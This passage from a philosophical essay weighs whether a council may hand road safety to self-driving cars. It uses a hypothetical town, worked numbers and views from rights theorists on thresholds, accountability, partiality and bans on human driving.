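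Her reply is right about the value of rectification, but the objection is about the Accountability Condition, which does concern what is permissible. A condition can be necessary for permission without being sufficient for it. A car must have working brakes before anyone may drive it on a public road, but working brakes don't give the driver permission to run people over. Similarly, an army might have to ensure that someone can answer for its weapons, but meeting that requirement wouldn't give it permission to kill anybody.

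Eggert is more worried about the choice between less harm and more accountability, which she calls the Reduction/Rectification Conflict. She says it would seem "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just so the duty to make amends has a firmer basis. This would treat people as means, as if some existed to suffer wrongs and others to make amends for them. She also thinks it would be incoherent. Whether a harm is wrongful matters because people have rights, so it can't matter more than protecting those rights.

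A defender of human drivers can avoid part of this charge, since she need not want anyone to do wrong so that somebody can put it right. She might regret every death and still believe that people owe one another a system in which someone answers for killing. She would then have to explain this to the people who will die under that system and would have lived if AI had been driving. Eggert allows that rectification may matter more in some cases than in others, and insists only that preventing the transgression of rights should come first.

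### One hundred deaths or forty

We can use the town to work out how much rectification would have to be worth. Suppose each death counts as one unit of badness, and rectifying a culpable death through a trial, an apology and punishment cancels a share *r* of its badness. If *r* is 0, rectification achieves nothing, and if *r* is 1, the death is no worse than if it had never happened. Human drivers cause 100 deaths, 70 of them culpable, so the remaining badness is 100 − 70*r*. The self-driving cars cause 40 deaths and leave no wrongdoer, so the badness is 40.

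Human driving is better only if 100 − 70*r* is less than 40, which means *r* must be greater than 60/70, or about 0.86. A trial and an apology would have to make a death only about one-seventh as bad as it would otherwise be. Hardly any bereaved family would agree that they do. But the result depends heavily on how many people the machines kill.

| Yearly deaths with machines | Human driving is better only if *r* exceeds |
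|---|---|
| 95 | 0.07 |
| 80 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 1 (impossible) |

If the cars caused 95 deaths, *r* would need to be only slightly more than 0.07 to justify keeping human drivers. Someone could easily believe that holding culpable killers to account makes up for that much of the badness of what they did, and could reasonably accept the five extra deaths. If the cars caused fewer than 30 deaths, no value of *r* would be high enough.

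These figures favor human drivers by assuming that all 70 culpable deaths lead to a full reckoning, but some drunk drivers die in their own crashes and others flee. If only 35 of the 70 deaths led to one, the remaining badness could not fall below 65, so the cars would still be better whatever the value of *r*.

Compensation changes the calculation a little. Insurers can pay the families under both systems, so suppose that payment cancels a fifth of the badness of every death. That leaves 80 units of badness under human driving and 32 with the cars. For human driving to be no worse, trials, apologies and punishment would have to cancel a further 0.69 of the badness of each culpable death, bringing the total cancelled, including by payment, to almost 0.89.

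A deeper reason to doubt that *r* could be high is that a trial for a culpable death responds to the wrong against the person who died but does nothing about the lost life. If rectification can cancel only the wrong, then even perfect justice leaves 100 lost lives under human driving, compared with 40 under AI driving.

Someone who believes in rights may reject the whole calculation, even though it favours the cars. Like the harm-reduction argument, it adds up losses across different people. Convicting the driver who killed one woman does nothing for another woman's family, yet the calculation counts it as offsetting the second woman's death. It also treats rectification as a benefit to be maximised. On a rights-based view, a victim or her family has a claim to rectification against a particular wrongdoer, and only once he has wronged her. When culpable deaths fall from 70 to none, the town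 hasn't left 70 claims unmet, because those claims never arose.

That objection also supports the case for the cars, but a rights theorist can object to adding up harms on behalf of the people machines harm, too. If Sparrow is right that we owe it to the surrendering soldiers that somebody can answer for killing them, saving a larger number of other people does not meet that claim. We would need to justify leaving it unmet, and reducing the total harm is not enough by itself.

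## How should a rights-based view weigh these reasons against lives saved?

Critics of the council can point to three moral reasons besides the number of deaths. The people the cars kill had a right that nobody kill them, the cars lack moral receptiveness, and after a death there may be nobody who can put the wrong right. What the council should do depends on how these reasons combine with the lives the cars save. They could count in at least five ways:

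- as a bar on delegation, whatever the numbers
- as a bar that gives way once delegation saves enough lives
- as weights on a scale, with the lives saved on the other side
- as tie-breakers, which matter only if both options are otherwise equally good
- as conditions on how the council delegates, such as setting up a compensation scheme

In the original version of the town, good cars reduce yearly deaths from 100 to 40. Suppose instead that mediocre cars reduce them only to 95, and that ten people again die under either system. The mediocre cars then spare 90 people and kill 85 others who would have lived.

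| How the reasons count | Good cars (40 deaths) | Mediocre cars (95 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bar | Wrong | Wrong |
| Bar that lifts if the cars spare three people for each one they kill | Just permissible | Wrong |
| Weights | Permissible unless the reasons outweigh 60 lives | Permissible unless they outweigh five lives |
| Tie-breakers | Permissible | Permissible |
| Conditions | Permissible if the council meets them | Permissible if the council meets them |

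Introducing the good cars is acceptable on most of these views, so people who disagree about the role of rights could still agree to do it. People disagree much more about the mediocre cars, even though these also save lives.

### A bar whatever the numbers

Absolutists believe that some acts are wrong no matter how much good they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this position to Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". An absolutist who believes that killing innocent people is always wrong might reject both fleets.

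But such a bar is hard to apply to a policy. Any transport system in a town of a million people is almost certain to kill somebody. If the bar covers every policy that is almost certain to kill, the council has to close the roads. If it covers only acts that will kill a known person, it forbids neither fleet, because in January nobody knows who will die.

Talbot and colleagues suggest that a constraint might weaken faster than the probability of harm falls. It could then be wrong to kill someone to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent risk of death for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing them. Francis and Karhu reply that it would be surprising if reasons against harming people differed so much in structure from reasons to benefit them. The suggestion wouldn't help the council much anyway, since its cars are almost certain to kill someone.

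An absolutist could instead prohibit delegation itself, holding that nobody may ever entrust a life-or-death decision to a machine that cannot grasp moral reasons. This rule would allow human driving, but it would forbid self-driving cars even if they would kill one person a year instead of 100, and few of the people at risk would welcome that. Eggert doesn't go this far, since she treats both of her reasons against delegation as pro tanto, meaning that they can be outweighed.

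### Why not infringe fewer rights?

Any view that includes constraints, absolute or not, faces the paradox of deontology. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Suppose that a driver infringes the right of anyone she kills, even if she is blameless, and that the council infringes the right of anyone its cars kill. Then there are 100 infringements a year with human drivers and 40 with the good cars. Someone who rejects the cars out of respect for rights is therefore choosing the system with more infringements.

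In 1974, Robert Nozick raised the general puzzle: if it matters so much that people obey a rule, how can it be wrong to break it once to prevent many more breaches? *Consequentializing Constraints* quotes Samuel Scheffler's later definition of the restrictions that create this puzzle. Roughly, they are restrictions that it is at least sometimes impermissible to violate, even when a violation would minimise total violations of the same restriction and have no other morally relevant effects.

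Nozick's own answer was that people are ends and not merely means, and that each has a separate life, so nobody may sacrifice one person for others. Scheffler showed that this does not solve the puzzle, because the other victims are also ends with separate lives, and there are more of them.

Frances Kamm appeals to inviolability, a moral status defined by what others may permissibly do to a person. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, everyone would have a lower status, because everyone would be someone whom others may kill for that purpose. A murderer who kills five people wrongs them terribly, but he does not lower their status, because his act does not make it permissible to kill them.

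One might object that people also want the status of being worth saving, which a morality of strict constraints seems to rate rather low. *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (2015) defends the appeal to inviolability against a criticism by Michael Otsuka. In the town, inviolability seems most relevant if a car swerves into one person to protect others. If Martin dies because the brakes were a little too slow, the council has not treated him as someone it may sacrifice.

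Another answer is that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. In *Constraints, you, and your victims*, Steuwer (2023) defends a version based on the relation between an agent and the people she would wrong. On such views, the council may not kill 30 people to stop drivers from killing 90, because the 30 would be its own victims.

That reasoning assumes that someone else causes the other 90 deaths. *Trolley problem and aggression* discusses Guido Pincione's comparison of a government to the bystander at the trolley switch, who has to deal with a danger she did not create. The council resembles her in some ways, but it also builds the roads and lets people drive on them.

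A town that runs its own buses is a clearer case. Suppose its bus drivers kill ten people a year, and self-driving buses would kill four. The town is responsible for the deaths under both systems, so a special responsibility for its own conduct gives it no reason to prefer drivers. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) makes a related point about individuals. If constraints only give each agent a reason not to kill, they offer no guidance to someone whose own later killings are at stake. The town should presumably choose the self-driving buses, unless something other than the constraint on killing counts against them.

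A more radical response denies that wrongs done to different people add up. On this view, 100 infringements are not worse than 40, because no one suffers the combined wrong. But the same reasoning applies to deaths, since no one suffers the combined harm of several deaths. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there would then be no reason to divert a trolley from five people towards one, or to avoid diverting it from one towards five. Likewise, the council would have no reason to prefer 40 deaths to 100.

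Even if it would be wrong for the council to introduce the cars, it is unclear what everyone else should hope for. *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* distinguishes "robust" deontology, on which we should want other people to respect constraints, from "quiet" deontology, on which a constraint restricts the agent but does not determine what the rest of us should prefer. On the robust view, residents should hope that the council keeps the human drivers, even though 60 more residents will die. On the quiet view, they may hope that the council wrongly introduces the cars. Both views are awkward for a council that answers to those residents.

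### How many lives lift the bar?

Most people who believe in constraints think they give way when enough is at stake. Rawling calls these threshold constraints, because they forbid an act only up to a certain point. For example, a threshold deontologist might say that it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives, but permissible to save a thousand.

The threshold can be fixed, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this sliding scale by comparing stepping on a snail with stepping on a baby, which would take much more to justify.

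Critics usually object that any particular threshold is arbitrary, such as a thousand lives rather than 900 or 2,000. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, attributes to Larry Alexander the worry that thresholds are ad hoc additions unconnected to the theory they are supposed to rescue. Some defenders would set them by consulting people's ordinary moral judgements, in something like a democratic process. That might be good enough for a council. A town also has to choose an exact speed limit, and the exact number can be somewhat arbitrary even though some speeds are safer than others.

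A more practical difficulty is deciding what to count. Suppose the prohibition on killing no longer applies once an act saves a thousand lives in total. The good cars save 60 a year, so they would fail this test over one year but pass it over 17, with 1,020 lives saved. If a government introduced them in 20 similar towns, they would pass in the first year. Yet the position of each person the cars kill is the same in all these cases. For a continuing policy, a ratio makes more sense as the threshold, such as three people spared for each person killed.

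Alexander also notices that people just short of a threshold could reach it by putting someone else in danger. If saving a thousand people would justify killing one, and only 999 are at risk, pulling one more person into danger would make it permissible to kill the one and save all thousand. Something similar could happen in the town if the cars killed 30 people who would have lived but spared only 89. If the council stopped gritting an icy road, human drivers would kill one more person a year, so the self-driving cars would spare 90 and reach the ratio of three to one.

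A council that refuses to install alcohol locks leaves human driving more dangerous than it has to be, which increases the number of people self-driving cars could save. So a defensible threshold for allowing these cars should count only lives that the council could not have saved in a less objectionable way.

### May the council, or must it?

If the cars pass the threshold, the council has a lesser-evil justification for introducing them. Philosophers used to assume that such a justification permits an act without requiring it. On this view, the bystander may divert the trolley from five people to one, but she may also leave the switch alone.

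Frowe (2018) disagrees in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*. She regards these cases as rescues. Ordinarily, we have a duty to rescue people unless we would have to sacrifice too much or violate someone else's rights. Diverting the trolley infringes the workman's right but does not violate it if the lesser-evil justification is sound. So the bystander must divert the trolley unless she would have to sacrifice too much.

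Some reply that killing a person is too much to require of anyone. This is a serious objection for a bystander, who may remember the workman's face for the rest of her life, but it is much weaker for council members, who only vote on a transport policy. If Frowe is right about individuals, the case for a duty is even stronger for public bodies.

Others defend the permission directly. Lillehammer (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, argues that the bystander may divert the trolley but does not have to. Kerah Gordon-Solmon and Theron Pummer accept that the bystander must divert it when the moral reasons for doing so outweigh the reasons against, but they deny that one side always outweighs the other when the two are not exactly equal.

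Gordon-Solmon and Pummer compare two career choices. If two law firms are otherwise alike, a slightly higher salary at one is enough to decide between them. But someone torn between law and philosophy will probably still be torn if the law firm offers a little more money, because the reasons for each career balance only roughly. They think the trolley case is similar. The reason not to kill the workman may roughly balance the reason to save five people, and also the reason to save six.

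They offer some numbers only as an illustration. Diverting the trolley onto one person might be optional if it saves between three and 15 people, and required if it saves more. Pushing someone in front of it might be optional only if it saves between 100 and 500 people, because the right not to be killed as a means is more stringent. Gordon-Solmon's own paper on the subject is *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023).

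The good cars kill 30 people, so under the first set of numbers they would have to spare at least 90 to be permissible and more than 450 to be required. They spare exactly 90, so the council could choose either system. Choosing the mediocre cars, which spare about 1.06 people for each one they kill, would be wrong. If the deaths counted as using people as a means, even the good cars would spare far too few people to be permissible.

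This calculation assumes that killing 30 to spare 90 is morally like killing one to spare three, 30 times over. That is a natural assumption for anyone who thinks each victim has a separate claim, though someone could reject it.

### Three to one, or sixty per cent

The good cars barely pass this illustrative threshold when the council describes its policy as killing 30 people to spare 90. If the council instead describes the policy as cutting everyone's risk by 60 per cent, the threshold doesn't seem to apply, because it specifies how much good must come from harming someone, and lowering a person's risk does not sound like harming her.

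| Description | Good cars | Mediocre cars |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths each year | 60 | 5 |
| People spared for each person killed who would have lived | 3 | 1.06 |
| Cut in each resident's yearly risk | 60% | 5% |

Francis and Karhu's medical robot is a smaller example of the same thing. If the operator knows which patient would survive without the drug, giving it means killing one healthy person to save two. If nobody knows, giving it halves each patient's risk of death. A threshold of three lives saved for each person killed would forbid giving the drug in the first case, but it has no obvious bearing on the second.

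The ratio also depends on how many of the people the good cars kill would have died anyway, which no one can observe. The example stipulates that ten of the 40 would have. If 30 would have, the cars would kill ten people who would have lived and spare 70, a ratio of seven to one. If none would have, the ratio would be 100 to 40, or 2.5 to one, and the cars would fail the test. The town would record 40 deaths in every case, so under a threshold based on this ratio, whether the cars are permissible could depend on a difference that no one can observe.

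The most sensible solution is to go back to the difference between a car that brakes too late and one that swerves into a pedestrian to save others. If Martin dies because the car could not stop in time, it seems accurate to describe his death as part of the risk that remains after the council has reduced it. The threshold should apply to the swerve. If the swerve saves two people, it fails a threshold of three to one, despite the fleet's good overall record.

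Whether the victim's death is intended matters too. According to *A Reply to McMahan*, Jeff McMahan until recently thought that a lesser-evil justification for intentionally killing people who are not liable requires an unusual catastrophe. A hundred road deaths a year would be hard to describe that way. But hardly any road deaths are intentional, so this requirement would apply to few of a self-driving car's actions.

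The description in terms of risk also has to be true of everyone it covers. In the version of the town where the cars are worse for cyclists, the council cannot claim to be cutting a cyclist's risk. It needs a lesser-evil justification for raising her risk, and it has quite a good one, because the cars prevent 63 deaths a year among other residents and add three among cyclists, a ratio of 21 to one. Anyone who accepts a threshold of three to one should accept the policy, although the council would still owe the cyclists compensation.

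### Reasons as weights

A threshold set as a ratio is much like a weight. If killing someone is three times as bad as letting someone die, then killing 30 people to save 90 is exactly as bad as letting the 90 die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sliding-scale threshold may give exactly the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent herself does.

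Deontologists and consequentialists can still disagree about what the council must do after its cars kill someone. For a deontologist, the council has a duty to each person its cars kill. The lives saved may outweigh that duty but do not cancel it, so the council may still have to apologise, explain itself or pay compensation. On a simple consequentialist calculation, the council has nothing to apologise for if it chose the better option.

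We also need some idea of how much the other reasons matter. Moral receptiveness and rectification would together have to be worth more than 60 lives a year to justify rejecting the good cars, and more than five to justify rejecting the mediocre ones. Someone could easily think that a town where people make these decisions and answer for them is worth five more deaths a year among a million residents, but not 60 more.

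Eggert doesn't assign weights, and she thinks the importance of rectification may vary from case to case. But she holds that preventing wrongs takes priority over rectifying them, which limits how much weight rectification can have. If the good cars infringe fewer rights than human drivers do, the prospect of punishing drivers afterwards can't justify keeping human drivers. The same is true of the mediocre cars, provided that fewer deaths mean fewer infringements.

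"Prevent wrongs first" does not always mean "save lives first". If only careless killings count as infringements, carefully built cars would infringe fewer rights than human drivers even if they killed more people, at 110 a year. A council that put preventing wrongs first but defined them this narrowly could choose the more dangerous cars.

### A value to promote and a duty owed

A rights-based view should also weigh Eggert's two reasons in different ways. The value she finds in rectifying wrongs is something to promote, like knowledge or public health. More of it is better, other things being equal, and a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another.

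But rectification has value only once something has gone wrong. Nobody should start a fire so that firefighters can put it out, however admirable their work is. The value of holding drivers to account is likewise a reason to deal properly with the 70 culpable deaths if they happen, but at most a weak reason to let them happen. This is why rectification would need an implausibly high value to outweigh the benefits of the good cars, as the calculation with *r* suggested.

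By contrast, Eggert thinks people owe one another a duty not to entrust moral decisions to something that lacks moral receptiveness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, duties to particular people explain who has standing to complain about a breach, which a duty to bring about a good state of affairs does not. The council can't make up for breaching this duty to Anna by keeping its duty to Ben.

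The duty is also owed to far more people than the cars kill. All 1,000,000 residents share the roads with the cars, so if delegation wrongs people in this way, it wrongs all of them, including those who never have an accident. Adding up a million small wrongs so that they could outweigh 60 deaths would be like letting one person die to cure enough headaches, which most people who believe in rights reject.

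It seems better to compare each resident's complaint with what she herself gains. The good cars cut a resident's yearly risk of death by 60 in a million. If she values her life at $5 million, as in the earlier example, that reduction is worth $300 a year to her. The mediocre cars cut her risk by five in a million, which is worth $25 a year. A resident who dislikes having machines make these decisions about her could reasonably turn down a benefit worth $25 a year, but she would need a much stronger objection to turn down one worth $300.

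Residents will disagree, and each can waive only her own claim. The council can't expose only the residents who consent to self-driving cars, so it will have to decide for everyone. A majority vote would be a fair way to decide, but those who lost could still have a valid complaint.

This comparison works only for residents whose risk falls. A cyclist whose risk rises can complain that the council has put her in greater danger and that it has handed decisions about her to a machine that cannot understand what it might do to her. She gets no benefit that outweighs either complaint, so the council has to justify its policy to her by its benefits to other people. The reason based on receptiveness should therefore raise the threshold somewhat in her case.

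### Breaking ties

These reasons could play a much weaker role, deciding only between options that are otherwise equally good. If human drivers and self-driving cars would both kill 40 people a year, the council should keep the drivers, because they can understand what they do and answer for it, but it should choose the cars if they would kill even one person fewer.

This view probably gives these reasons too little weight. It implies the council must switch to the cars to reduce deaths from 100 to 99, even if this meant nobody could ever again answer for a road death. It would also make the reasons almost irrelevant in practice, because two systems will hardly ever kill exactly the same number of people.

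One could extend the idea to rough ties, but Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's example of the two careers suggests that a small additional reason does not settle a choice between options that balance only roughly. If the good cars fall in the range where the council may choose either system, a slight preference for accountability won't create a duty to keep human drivers. The council could still act on that preference because it wants the town to be a place where people answer for deaths on the road, and nobody could show that it had made a mistake.

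### Conditions on how to delegate

The reasons could also affect how the council delegates without affecting whether it may. If people owe one another a way of putting wrongs right, the council could set up a fund that pays the families without disputing fault, and require a named official to explain each death to them. If they owe one another decisions that respond to moral reasons, it could have people debate and approve the rules for crashes before the cars go on sale.

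Simpson and Müller offer a model for such conditions in their discussion of military robots. Public authorities set what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must achieve. Engineers must build to that level, and users must stay within the stated limits. Suppose engineers design a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses under one within the limit because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if the piers give way in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault.

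They also discuss a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in some patients. Suppose the drug ought to have this effect on no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether it meets this standard, because regulators need figures for everyone who takes it to judge that. The company might still owe that patient compensation, even if it has done nothing blameworthy. In the same way, Martin's death would not show by itself that the cars fell below the council's standard, and his family could have a claim even if the cars met it.

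Simpson and Müller set two conditions for military robots, that they pose less risk than people would and that they pose as little risk as is feasible. Both conditions could also apply to the cars in the town. The mediocre cars meet the first but fail the second if somebody could have built the good ones. This seems right. A manufacturer whose cars kill 95 people a year, when cars that kill 40 are available, should not be able to defend itself by pointing out that human drivers would have killed 100.

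Conditions are attractive because meeting them often does little to reduce the number of lives saved. A compensation scheme, for example, does not make the cars more dangerous. But other conditions would lead to more deaths. If a public review of the software delayed the good cars by two years, 120 more people in total would die on the roads, and the council would have to decide whether the review was worth those deaths. The condition is really a bar on delegation if the council must hold the review whatever the delay, and a weight if the council may skip it to save enough lives.

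Some conditions can't be met, either. The council can compensate a family, but it can't find a culpable person if there isn't one. Human judgement at the design stage can't cover situations the designers never imagined. Conditions answer the parts of the objections that good institutions can deal with, but the remaining parts still need a weight or a threshold.

### If people could do almost as well with help

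Besides keeping its present drivers or switching to self-driving cars, the council could use AI to help people drive. Software might brake when a driver fails to notice a hazard, warn her when she is tired and stop her from speeding, while leaving the steering and the choice of route to her. If this saved nearly as many lives as self-driving cars would, it would be harder to argue that the council had to let AI do the rest of the driving.

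The ethics of self-defence includes a requirement of necessity. Someone entitled to defend himself may not break an attacker's arm if he could escape just as safely by closing a door. Applied to delegation, this requirement would rule out letting AI decide whom to harm if the council could reduce harm just as much in a less objectionable way.

Suppose assisted driving would save 50 lives a year, compared with 60 for self-driving cars. Fifty people would still die each year under assisted driving, 20 of them because a driver was at fault. Suppose also that the same ten people would die under either system. Self-driving cars would then spare 40 people who would have died under assisted driving, and kill 30 who would have lived.

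| Change to self-driving cars from | Fewer deaths each year | People spared for each person killed who would have lived | Cut in each resident's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted driving (100 deaths) | 60 | 3 | 60% |
| Assisted driving (50 deaths) | 10 | 1.33 | 20% |

The case for the cars is now much weaker, even though they are no more dangerous than before. The council could save 50 of the 60 people while leaving human beings in charge, so it can credit the cars with only ten lives. The cars now fail a three-to-one threshold. If the reasons against delegation are weights, they have to outweigh ten lives instead of 60. Rectification would have to cancel only half the badness of each of the 20 culpable deaths, down from about 86% in the original comparison.

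The verdict stays the same on some views. If the reasons only break ties, saving ten lives is enough to decide in favour of the cars. Simpson and Müller's requirement that risk be as low as feasible also favours the cars, because it compares only the risks, not whether a human is involved.

Strictly speaking, the cars also pass the test of necessity, because assisted driving would leave ten more people dead each year. If the council chose assisted driving, those people's families could ask why it had let them die so that someone who can respond to moral reasons would be driving. A test that ignored those deaths would be too strict. But the test would be too lax if the cars passed whenever they saved even one more life, because no other moral reason could then matter when a machine performed slightly better. The council should therefore ask whether saving the ten additional lives is worth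 what the town gives up.

The self-driving cars would reduce a typical resident's yearly risk of death by a further ten in a million, which is worth $50 on the earlier valuation. Many people would give up a human driver for that, and some would not. The choice is close enough that a council could decide either way without obviously wronging anyone, as long as it does not conceal the ten deaths.

Assisted driving is a real alternative only if the driver still makes decisions. If the software is so good that she stops watching the road, the town may get neither a receptive decision-maker nor the expected safety. It would be hard to justify ten deaths a year for the sake of a driver who isn't paying attention. She might also take the blame for a crash she was in no position to prevent. People who supervise sentencing software can also stop making real decisions, since they tend to approve whatever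 it recommends.

The result also depends on how many lives the alternatives to self-driving cars would save. If assistance saved only 20 of the 60 lives, leaving 80 deaths a year, rejecting self-driving cars would mean 40 more deaths a year. If alcohol locks and phone-blocking devices prevented every culpable death, even the harm-reduction argument would support keeping human drivers.

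## Does the answer differ for cars, weapons and courts?

A threshold of three people spared for each person killed may suit a town choosing its cars, but it is little use to an army choosing weapons or a court sentencing burglars. Eggert thinks the moral principles, as well as the numbers, may change from one setting to another. In her view, different kinds of machines have to follow different principles from one another and from people.

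Eggert starts from the assumption, which some philosophers dispute, that the same morality applies to people everywhere. A woman fighting off a burglar and a soldier fighting off an invader must meet the same conditions for using force. But the rules for machines seem to vary with the setting. In an unavoidable crash, a self-driving car should minimise the harm to everyone involved, while an autonomous weapon should attack only people who are liable to be killed. Neither rule quite fits human beings, because a driver may put her own life first, and a soldier who kills the wrong person may have an excuse that no robot could have. Eggert calls this pattern Double Divergence.

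### Different principles or different facts?

We can test her claim by keeping the machines the same and changing who is in danger. Suppose a man is driving a lorry at a shopper in a market, and an empty self-driving car could stop him by ramming his cab, which would kill him. One person dies either way, but the man is liable and the shopper is not, so the car should stop him if it does anything. A rule that only minimised deaths would not distinguish between the two. Now suppose an air-defence system is about to shoot down a missile over a city, and the timing of its shot determines whether the wreckage falls on one person or on five. Nobody on the ground is liable, so the system should endanger the one, just as a car should.

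For both cars and weapons, the right rule depends on who is in danger, not on the kind of machine. This can be explained by a single principle that forbids harming people unless they are liable, meaning they have lost their right not to be harmed, or harming them is the lesser evil. Hardly anyone on the roads is liable, so the principle there mostly means keeping harm to innocent people low. In war some people are liable, so armies have to identify them and spare everyone else.

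The difference between drivers and cars has a similar explanation. The principle that nobody has to make an enormous sacrifice for strangers can apply to both, but it permits only the driver to refuse such a sacrifice, because an empty car has no life to give up.

Eggert points out that soldiers who kill innocent people often have at least a partial excuse, because they act under duress or with very poor information. Nothing can excuse a robot in this way, so she concludes that the principles for robots must be stricter. But an excuse reduces blame without making the act permissible. If a terrified 19-year-old soldier at a checkpoint shoots a father who was reaching for his papers, we have reason to blame him less, but he still wasn't permitted to shoot. A robot at that checkpoint would have to follow the same rule the soldier broke.

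Excuses do matter when we judge the people who send the robot. The officer who deploys it is not at the checkpoint, and she may have had months to study its test results. Replacing the young soldier with a robot therefore moves the decision to people who are under much less pressure and have much less excuse for getting it wrong.

So Double Divergence is a good description of the instructions engineers should write, but it does not show that morality has separate basic principles for machines. Eggert is still right to warn that, in practice, simply copying the rules for human drivers into a car would be a mistake. But how much weight each reason against delegation has depends on the facts of each setting.

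### May my car put me first?

The people a car might hit are almost never morally liable to be harmed, and a driver in an emergency barely deliberates. The objection that machines lack moral receptiveness is therefore weakest for cars. The evidence that machines reduce harm is also best for cars. Governments still have to decide whose safety the cars should favour. Eggert calls this the Problem of Partiality, because a driver may favour herself but a government has to treat its citizens' lives as equal.

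Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, reviews proposals about who should choose how a car behaves in a crash. Jason Millar thinks owners should, because a car should stand in for its owner's moral outlook. Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues suggest an "ethical knob" that the car's user could set. Patrick Lin calls letting people choose a "terrible idea", because some of them might pick settings based on racist ideologies. Nyholm raises the possibility of a compromise that limits everyone's settings but lets people be more altruistic than others if they sincerely want to be. Giving people some choice might make it easier to hold them responsible for the result.

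Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that even selfish owners should want everyone's car to have the same settings. The table illustrates why with invented figures for the town, giving an owner's yearly risk of dying on the road, per 100,000.

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Her car protects her | 3.5 | 4.8 |

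Whatever the other cars do, she is safer in one that protects her. But if every resident chooses such a car, each has a risk of 4.8 instead of 4.0, and 48 people die each year instead of 40. They need a common rule to get the lower risk.

Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues found a similar conflict in surveys. People wanted other people's cars to minimise harm, but preferred to use a car that would save them. Nyholm gives little weight to these answers, partly because few people have much experience of self-driving cars and partly because the researchers did not ask for justifications. Nobody could seriously defend a rule that requires everyone's car but their own to be impartial. In 2016, a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would always prioritise their owners. He retracted the statement after an outcry, claiming it had been taken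 out of context.

The problem gets smaller if we separate refusing to sacrifice oneself from killing somebody else to survive. A driver who sees a runaway lorry heading for five people does not have to put her car in its way, but that doesn't mean she may swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to avoid the lorry herself. If regulators forbid cars to kill bystanders to protect their passengers, they take away nothing the passengers were entitled to. Making her car drive into the lorry's path with her inside would take away her right to refuse to sacrifice herself.

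Most real choices are less dramatic. Braking harder might slightly increase the passenger's risk of whiplash and greatly reduce a pedestrian's risk of a broken leg. Regulators have to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other, and here it seems reasonable to ask them to be impartial.

A government that wants fewer deaths might still let cars favour their passengers somewhat. Many of the people Bonnefon and his colleagues surveyed did not want to be forced to buy a harm-minimising car. If half the town refused to buy impartial cars and kept driving, about 70 people might die each year, whereas 48 would die if everyone bought cars that favoured their passengers. The council could avoid this trade-off by banning human driving.

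### May a government ban human driving?

The legal scholar Michael Dorf defended a ban on human driving in 2016, arguing that it would save many lives. Sparrow and Mark Howard reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by arguing that people have a right not to be exposed to unnecessary risks. In their view, once self-driving cars are safer than people, affordable and widely available, anyone who insists on driving creates a risk that she could easily have avoided. They describe her as "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", and think the law would be justified in stopping her, as it stops drunk drivers.

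An argument published in 2022 opposes any such mandate. It relies on John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, according to which the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Many philosophers take "harm" here to mean a violation of someone's rights. Otherwise, the state could forbid a divorce because it would make one spouse miserable. The argument has two premises:

1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates other people's rights.
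2. Someone who drives herself instead of using a self-driving car does not violate anyone's rights.
3. So the state may not require people to use self-driving cars.

Sparrow and Howard would reject the second premise. The defence of that premise begins with the observation that people impose unnecessary risks on one another all the time. A man who jogs round his neighbourhood might knock somebody over, and he could have used the treadmill in his garage instead, but he does nothing wrong by going out. So any right against unnecessary risk must cover only significant risks.

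The next step is to compare two drivers. Suppose an ordinary drive imposes a risk of X on other people, and a self-driving car would impose a smaller risk, Y. Someone who drives for fun instead of watching television adds a risk of X, while someone who drives to work instead of taking a self-driving car adds only X − Y. Hardly anyone thinks the first driver violates other people's rights. Since the second adds less risk, she doesn't violate them either.

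The comparison is flawed because watching television does not provide the pleasure of driving. By the argument's definition, an unnecessary risk is one that a person could avoid without losing the benefits of what she is doing, so driving for fun may not be an unnecessary risk. Driving to work often is, because a self-driving car would get most commuters there just as well.

Defenders of the argument also have to explain why the state may ban drunk driving and require indicator lights. They answer that drunk driving and hand signals add much more risk than choosing to drive oneself does. This is plausible for drunk driving but less plausible for hand signals. In the town, human drivers kill two and a half times as many people as the good self-driving cars do, and nobody would expect deaths to rise that much if drivers went back to signalling by hand. If the state may require indicator lights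 because of the risk to others, it is hard to see why it may not require the good cars. The case against a mandate is much better for the mediocre cars, which kill 95 people a year, because human driving is only about 5 per cent more dangerous than they are.

The risk of any single journey is tiny. In 2014, Americans drove about 93 million miles for every death on the road. But a law applies to everybody's journeys at once. A driver going 33 miles per hour in a 30 zone also adds hardly any danger, yet few people conclude that speed limits violate her rights.

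The Harm Principle is more useful for deciding which deaths a mandate may aim to prevent. Suppose 25 of the 60 people the cars save each year are drivers who would have killed only themselves. Mill's principle gives the state no reason to protect them by force, so the case for a mandate would rest on the other 35. In the version of the town where the cars endanger cyclists more than human drivers do, the cyclists could use Sparrow and Howard's right to object to the cars.

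A government could instead require assisted driving. In the earlier example, this reduced deaths to 50 a year, so human drivers would be only a quarter more dangerous than self-driving cars. People could keep driving, and a ban would be much harder to justify.

### When some of the targets are liable

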